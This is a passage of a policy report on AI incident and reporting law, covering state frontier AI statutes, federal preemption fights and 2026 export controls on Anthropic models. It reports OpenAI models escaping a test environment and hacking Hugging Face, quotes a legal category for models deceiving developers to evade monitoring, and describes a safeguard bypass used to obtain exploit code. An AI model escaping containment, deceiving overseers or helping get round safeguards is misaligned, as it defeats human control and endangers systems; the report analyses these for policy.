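In 2005, under George W. Bush, EPA notified Congress that it was considering requiring reports every other year instead of every year. Members of Congress, states and environmental groups objected during the waiting period, and EPA dropped the idea in 2006. The wait gave opponents time to organize before EPA had proposed a rule, as Congress presumably intended.

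In December 2006, EPA relaxed the reporting requirements. A factory could already use a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities, if its total waste of that chemical was no more than 500 pounds a year. EPA raised this limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, as long as no more than 2,000 pounds was released into the environment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop reporting any quantities. Twelve states sued in 2007.

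Congress ended the dispute before the courts did, with a March 2009 spending law that voided the 2006 rule and restored the old requirements. Democrats then controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, and the relaxed rule might well have lasted if the election had gone differently. The original statute therefore did not save the inventory by itself, but it limited how much EPA could take away, and many people noticed what was missing because the inventory was published. In 2019 Congress added more than 150 of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS to the inventory.

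### Which drafting choices mattered

The table sets the five main laws side by side.

| Law | Source of the duty | Expiry date | Who sees the reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials may ask | 11 December 2026 | Officials | Lapsed for six weeks in 2025 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No duty, only protection for sharing | 11 December 2026 | Agencies and other companies | Lapsed twice |
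| Corporate Transparency Act | Statute, with a broad power to exempt | None | Officials, police and some banks | Treasury exempted over 99% of companies |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Agency rule | None | The public | EPA proposed to end most of it |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Statute, with limits on changes | None | The public | EPA relaxed it in 2006; Congress restored it in 2009 |

Putting the duty in the statute helps, but an exemption power can cancel most of the benefit, as it did with the Corporate Transparency Act. Some flexibility is necessary because Congress cannot foresee every company whose report would be useless. The 1986 act handles this better because EPA can adjust the thresholds but must still require reporting of most releases. If Congress had required the Treasury's exemptions to leave most companies reporting, the 2025 rule would have been plainly illegal.

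Sunset clauses are meant to make Congress reconsider powers that might have become unnecessary or abusive, and Nancy Mace objected to the AI reporting duty partly because it had no sunset clause. But the recent extensions of the Defense Production Act show little sign that Congress reconsidered its powers. Congress could get the same benefit by ordering a review on a fixed date while leaving the law in force. If it wants the law to expire, it could choose a date well away from the end of the fiscal year and specify what happens to pending reports and to information that companies have already filed.

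Publishing reports creates users who will complain if the reports stop, and it affects who can show the injury needed to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that voters were injured when they could not get information that a campaign finance law entitled them to see. A right to sue is most useful while the information is still missing. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, decided the same year, the Court ruled that a group could not sue a company over late reports under the 1986 toxics law, because the company had since filed them and a ruling would have done nothing for the group.

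The Corporate Transparency Act lets state and local police see confidential ownership records if a court authorizes it. That gives states a stronger claim of injury from losing the records than outsiders would have had if BIS had finalized an AI rule and then repealed it. A court may still find the states' loss too speculative, but they can point to investigations that might need the records.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

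These laws can fail in similar ways to the 2023 AI reporting requirement. In each case, officials depend on companies for information they cannot easily get elsewhere, and the companies would mostly prefer not to provide it. An administration that dislikes the reports can use whatever discretion the law allows to limit them, as the Treasury did. AI reporting under the DPA would face almost all of these problems at the same time, since section 705 permits but does not require officials to request information, has an expiry date, and keeps the answers from the public.

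The politics of AI reporting differ because so few companies would have to report. BIS expected at most 15 respondents, compared with 32 million under the Corporate Transparency Act. Bessent could present the ownership exemption as relief for small businesses nationwide, but that argument hardly works for companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But a few rich companies can also lobby more effectively than millions of small ones. They can offer officials voluntary briefings instead of mandatory reports, which might satisfy an administration that doesn't want to enforce reporting requirements.

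Publication greatly helped the Toxics Release Inventory, but it suits AI less well. A factory's neighbors can use its benzene emissions figures without endangering anyone, whereas details of how a developer guards its model weights would help thieves. Congress could still require BIS to publish totals from the reports and give its own committees the right to see the rest. The reports would then have some users, though probably not as broad a group as the toxics data has.

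Compute thresholds are also difficult to fix in law because their meaning changes over time. Congress could safely set thresholds in pounds in the 1986 act because an amount of benzene that was dangerous then is still dangerous. An agency has to be able to adjust a compute threshold, but an unwilling agency could raise it until nobody has to report. The 1986 act suggests a solution in which Congress lets the agency change the number as long as the new one still covers, say, the developers of the most capable models on the market. This would stop the agency from quietly exempting everyone, though it would have to measure capability, and developers would argue about the results.

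Delays in reporting also matter more for AI. Researchers could estimate a missing year of EPA emissions data from fuel sales and the years on either side, but nobody could reconstruct what an AI developer was planning in a given month or how well it was guarding a model it has since replaced. If a court restored a register of company owners after 19 months, most entries would still be accurate, provided the Treasury had not deleted them, but an AI developer may train and release several generations of models in that time.

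## State reporting laws and federal attempts to override them

States have passed their own reporting laws since Trump ended the federal requirement. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. Developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, neither of which the 2023 order required, but they don't have to notify any state before a training run. Trump and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws but have not displaced these three so far. The compute threshold is a more immediate weakness, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 did not reach it.

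### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. His signing statement presented California's policies as a model for others while the country lacked a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that had passed its House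 110–0 and its Senate 52–5, MeriTalk SLG reported.

All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that this figure matches the one in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

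The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

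The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its models inside the company. The law mostly lets the developer decide how to address each subject. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

A large developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Both may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

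California receives two kinds of confidential report. One is a summary, normally filed every three months, of any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Companies often use a model internally before they release it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart from Anthropic that includes three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The summaries are the only regular filing from which the state could learn about the dangers of such models before release.

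The other confidential report concerns a "critical safety incident," which means one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

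New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, as does the engrossed text (the version printed after a bill passes its first chamber) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table shows where the laws differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General |
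| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Three months, or another schedule the agency accepts |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
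| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

All three states require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois list the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns at least 5% of it. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement, and it can be fined $1,000 for each day without one. Both states will charge large developers for the cost of running the system, so their offices should depend less on yearly budget decisions than the federal testing center does.

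Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency requirements and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the findings. State officials can request the audit report, but under the engrossed text they also receive a redacted version, so the auditor may see information that they do not.

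Only each state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to report incidents, but these laws set no penalty if it doesn't. That could matter for a laboratory that relies on investors' money and has little revenue.

### What the states collect and what they leave out

The incident reports fill a gap in the federal reporting requirement, which did not require companies to notify anyone when something went wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have asked about incidents in its quarterly questions, but the answers might have arrived months after the incident.

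The frameworks published under the state laws are also new. They let anyone compare a developer's public promises with its conduct, which outsiders could not do with the 2024 federal survey because companies answered it in confidence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

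Whistleblower protection can reveal information that a company would rather not report. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell state or federal officials, or their own managers, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection under the state's AI law. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out most of a company's engineers. California's general whistleblower law still protects those engineers if they report a violation, but a serious danger may not break any law. New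 York dropped whistleblower protection and audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

None of these laws requires a developer to announce a training run. California's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but the company need not publish anything about the model until release. The disclosure statements come closest to advance notice. A large developer new to frontier AI would have to file one before training a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and the state would learn that the company was developing frontier AI but not what it was training. An established developer would already have a statement on file.

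The states also don't collect the locations or computing power of large clusters, or a list of who holds each model's weights. Cloud companies that don't train their own frontier models have no duties under these laws. California's law doesn't include the follow-up questions that BIS planned.

New York could fill some of these gaps without new legislation. Its office may write regulations and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. Requiring notice of large training runs arguably fits that description, although a developer could object that the legislature chose what developers must report and left this out.

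All three states may forward incident reports to the federal government, so federal officials could also learn about incidents that federal law did not require companies to report.

### California's first year

California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, so there is little public evidence of how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received. The best-known incident of 2026 did not have to be reported.

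In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and used security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. State officials said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition of a critical safety incident may explain this. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the damage is very large. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if it is directed at the developer, involves a material increase in catastrophic risk, and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The models escaped during testing, though it is debatable whether a test that went so wrong was "designed" to produce that result.

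SB 53 only encourages developers to follow best practice in their disclosures, so the state still relies on them to report most accidents that hurt no one voluntarily. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to warn officials of danger. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster while doing much less harm, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it also called for a stronger law, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

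California Attorney General Rob Bonta has meanwhile used other powers, announcing a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can produce much more detail than the "short and plain statement" in an incident report, but officials first have to know about the incident, which in this case OpenAI had disclosed.

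In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The accusation of deception overlaps with SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim, and it doesn't depend on how much compute a developer used.

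The most specific complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

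OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its safety work, and it says the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This answer is plausible for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a rating for Astra in that category, but less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If OpenAI assessed that risk under the newer framework, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own policy.

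The complaint shows the value of making companies publish their policies, because a small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's framework with its model reports. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague framework. A company can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes a justification. The fine for three violations would be at most $3 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

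*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and then lets the state check their claims. The report concludes that California needs stronger ways to evaluate those claims and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, bringing some of the expertise the office needs to read companies' reports.

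### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, many used considerably less, and the figures include training after the initial run. The state laws also count that later training, so Anthropic's figures and the legal threshold are roughly comparable.

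Anthropic itself is probably still covered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier developer as one that "has trained" or started to train a frontier model, and neither sets a date after which an old model stops counting, so one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the 2026 models, and a commenter on the forum post guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, exceeded the threshold. Illinois defines a frontier developer as one that "trains" such a model, so a company that had stopped training them might argue that it no longer qualified.

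Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier models. A developer's framework covers its frontier models, it must publish a report when it releases a new one, and the incidents it must report are those involving frontier models. Anthropic could be a large frontier developer and still have no duty under SB 53 to publish a risk assessment for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the frontier threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

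California's whistleblower chapter is an exception because it refers to foundation models, without a compute threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a smaller model and still be protected. Illinois ties its whistleblower section to frontier models, which gives the same employee less protection.

The three laws do not cover a developer whose models all stay below the threshold, even if it earns billions of dollars and its models are among the best in the world. Such a case was unlikely when the states took the threshold from Biden's order, but improvements in training have made it more realistic. The same commenter guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that techniques introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model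 with about 10^26 operations, and the laws apply only above that figure.

Some models that start below the compute threshold may later be covered, because the laws count both the original training run and any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is exempt. If the developer later trains that model with another 2 × 10^25 operations to make a new version, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered.

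Training a new model from scratch resets the compute count. The definitions also don't mention distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can benefit from the larger one's training, but it isn't clear that the developer must count that compute toward the smaller model's total.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because none of the laws requires developers to publish their training compute. The Midas Project could point to missing risk tiers, but it would have trouble proving that a particular model exceeded the threshold if the developer denied it. The attorney general could demand the figure in an investigation. A rule requiring developers to state whether each model exceeds the threshold would be easy to follow and would reveal few trade secrets.

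In all three states, agencies can recommend changes to the threshold, but only the legislature can make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether others can verify this. New York's office must include any recommended changes in a yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, by which time developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

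This is slower than Biden's order, which let the Commerce Department set the threshold, but it prevents an unfriendly agency from raising the threshold. The states could lower it to the EU's 10^25 without burdening small firms much, because the $500 million revenue test would still limit the main duties to large companies. Another option is to keep identifying developers by compute and revenue but apply the duties to all of a covered developer's most capable models. That would close the gap for companies like Anthropic, but not for a company whose models all stay below the threshold.

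### The failed moratoriums of 2025

Congress first tried to block state AI laws before SB 53 had passed. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. The Senate tied the provision to federal money for broadband, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. House Republican leaders later tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill but dropped it in early December.

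The ten-year moratorium would have especially weakened reporting requirements because it included no federal reporting duty. With the 2023 order already revoked, a developer could have had no legal duty to tell any American government about the dangers of its models.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, a few days after the defense bill effort failed. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs federal agencies to pressure states in the meantime.

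The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious candidates for that part of the list. The order's main example of a bad law, however, is a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false results.

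The order also required Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for some of the remaining funds in a federal broadband program, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to pass such laws, or not to enforce those it already had. If a state agreed not to enforce its reporting law, the law would remain on the books, but companies could ignore it for as long as the grant lasted.

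Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Less than a year after revoking Biden's reporting requirement, Trump asked an agency to consider a new one, at least partly to override state laws.

The FCC had 90 days from the publication of Commerce's list to start. If Commerce had published the list on its deadline of 11 March 2026, the FCC's deadline would have been 9 June. But Commerce had not published it by April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun. Commerce had also missed its deadline for the broadband conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission had missed its deadline for a statement on when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. A White House official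 promised more progress in the following weeks and months. Technology companies and state lawmakers were still waiting to learn which laws the task force would challenge.

One item the order called for did appear in March, when Congress received a four-page list of priorities, rather than a bill, recommending a national framework that would override state laws. The order had directed that the recommendation leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety, but it gave no such protection to laws on catastrophic risk.

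Trump's order did not deter the states much. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. But Axios reported that the White House had been calling Republican-led states to get AI bills changed, so the administration may have had more influence over pending bills.

### Why an order cannot override a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order has legal force only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power behind it. Neither has given presidents a general power to cancel state AI laws, and Trump did not claim one in his order. The order directs federal agencies to use their existing powers, and its closing section requires them to act within applicable law.

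A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through a regulation, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that it can do so only if Congress has given it power to act. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio. A developer's tests for biological weapons risk have little to do with either, so a reporting standard from the FCC would face a strong legal challenge.

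To overturn a state law, the task force has to persuade a court. The order suggests arguing that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a challenge.

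The First Amendment may be the greater threat to state reporting laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the social media company X was likely to succeed in challenging parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to express opinions about its models. The state could reply that descriptions of security practices and test results are mostly facts about a product. Confidential incident reports would probably be easier to defend than published frameworks, since they resemble the accident reports that governments require in many industries. If a court struck down the publication rules, the rest of SB 53 could stay in force, because the law makes its provisions severable.

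California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If an agency signed a contract that barred a developer from disclosing certain tests or incidents, the state could lose that information even if Congress had not preempted the law and no court had ruled on it.

California and New York may let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, though developers in New York must still send the state a copy of each report. Illinois lets a qualifying federal standard replace compliance with its entire act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A strong federal reporting rule could therefore replace much of what the states require without overriding their laws. Preemption is necessary mainly if the federal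 rule is weaker than the state rules, or if Congress wants to stop states from adding to it.

### The three-year preemption proposal

Congress can override state laws, and a bipartisan draft bill published on 4 June 2026 proposed to do so for three years. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan called their bill the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

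Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal requirements. Large frontier developers, defined by the same $500 million revenue test, would have to publish frameworks much like California's and explain how they protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from internal use. Penalties could reach up to $1 million a day, so a company that ignored a requirement for a month could face $30 million in penalties, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation under SB 53.

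Trahan's office wrote in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. It is also hard to separate development from deployment in laws of this kind. A framework under SB 53 covers how the developer secures a model before release as well as decisions to release it, and an incident can happen during testing or after release.

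Three years is a long time in AI. Preemption doesn't repeal a state law, so California could enforce SB 53 again once the period ended. But by then the state's office might have lost its expert staff, and it would have no recent reports of its own. The state would also have had little reason to update its compute threshold. However, a fixed end date would give supporters of a national standard a reason to show that the standard worked.

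AI safety groups immediately opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify blocking state laws. The main frontier AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

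### One national standard or several state laws

Trump's order makes the usual arguments for a single standard, that fifty sets of rules would be difficult to follow, especially for start-ups, and that one state should not set policy for the whole country. Levi and colleagues likewise describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

The patchwork of state laws on frontier reporting is small so far. Three states have nearly the same definitions, and New York amended its law to move closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three have effectively created a national compliance standard, since developers offer their models throughout the country. A company could prepare most of the documents once and report incidents to all three states within 72 hours. Start-ups rarely train models with more than 10^26 operations,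 and those that do are exempt from the main duties until their revenue passes $500 million. The order's complaint is more persuasive for state AI laws in general, which cover many more companies and vary much more.

A better argument for a national standard is that the federal government can use the reports in ways that states can't. It has experts with access to classified information about weapons, it can compare a developer's account with intelligence about foreign threats, and it controls exports of advanced chips. Notice of training runs and a register of clusters would be most useful to an office with those resources. Using a single office would also give thieves one target instead of three, though that target would be larger.

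Supporters of state laws reply that a federal standard must exist before it can replace them. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The history of the federal reporting requirement supports his argument, since Trump ended it by revoking Executive Order 14110. He could not revoke California's SB 53 that way, and the effort to challenge it through federal agencies soon fell behind schedule.

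State laws also carry political risk, because an attorney general could lose interest and stop enforcing one, and private citizens could not sue for the penalties instead. But a developer would escape enforcement entirely only if this happened in three states, whereas after preemption it would take inaction by only one federal agency. Congress could reduce that risk by overriding state reporting laws only while an equally strong federal duty is in force and the responsible agency is collecting the reports. If the federal duty lapsed or officials stopped enforcing it, the state laws would apply again without being reenacted.

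## The return of federal oversight by executive action in 2026

In June 2026, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed an order asking frontier developers to let the government examine their models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. OpenAI then limited a release at the government's request, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. None of this required a new law. The terms of the pre-release testing are still secret.

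### From Mythos to the June order

The administration changed course out of concern about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Someone who finds a flaw unknown to a program's maker can attack every computer running that program until the maker issues a patch.

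Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed an order privately on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of the draft. The main change was reportedly to cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

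Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model."

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The aim was to let defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, find and fix flaws before attackers could use the same model. The order separately set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how vulnerabilities were found and patches distributed.

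The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before those partners received it, and they may receive it well before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits what agencies can do under that section but does not ban licensing altogether, because another clause preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permitting system anyway without a statute authorizing it, and that the order invokes none.

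The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new funding. It also warns that developers could decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive model details might attract attackers. Critics had raised the same worry about theft in 2024.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled," O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The order did change the administration's direction, as Warner said, but it did not restore the 2023 reporting duty, since it did not require developers to give the government any information.

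### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

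The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as Sacks described it. He said a partner trusted by both sides, which Anthropic later identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

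In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the method it had seen demonstrated exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It argued that withdrawing a model for a weakness like this would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but officials could check its claim by running the same test. If the claim is correct, the letter kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could do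 with models still on sale.

Commerce's choice of company also drew suspicion. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to many more models.

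### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect without a public rule or comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Washington had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train models, but never to a model itself.

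The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the agency require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Fable's reported abilities gave some factual support for that concern, but it finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner.

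It is also doubtful that a customer's use of a model counts as an export. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if the technology or source code was not handed over.

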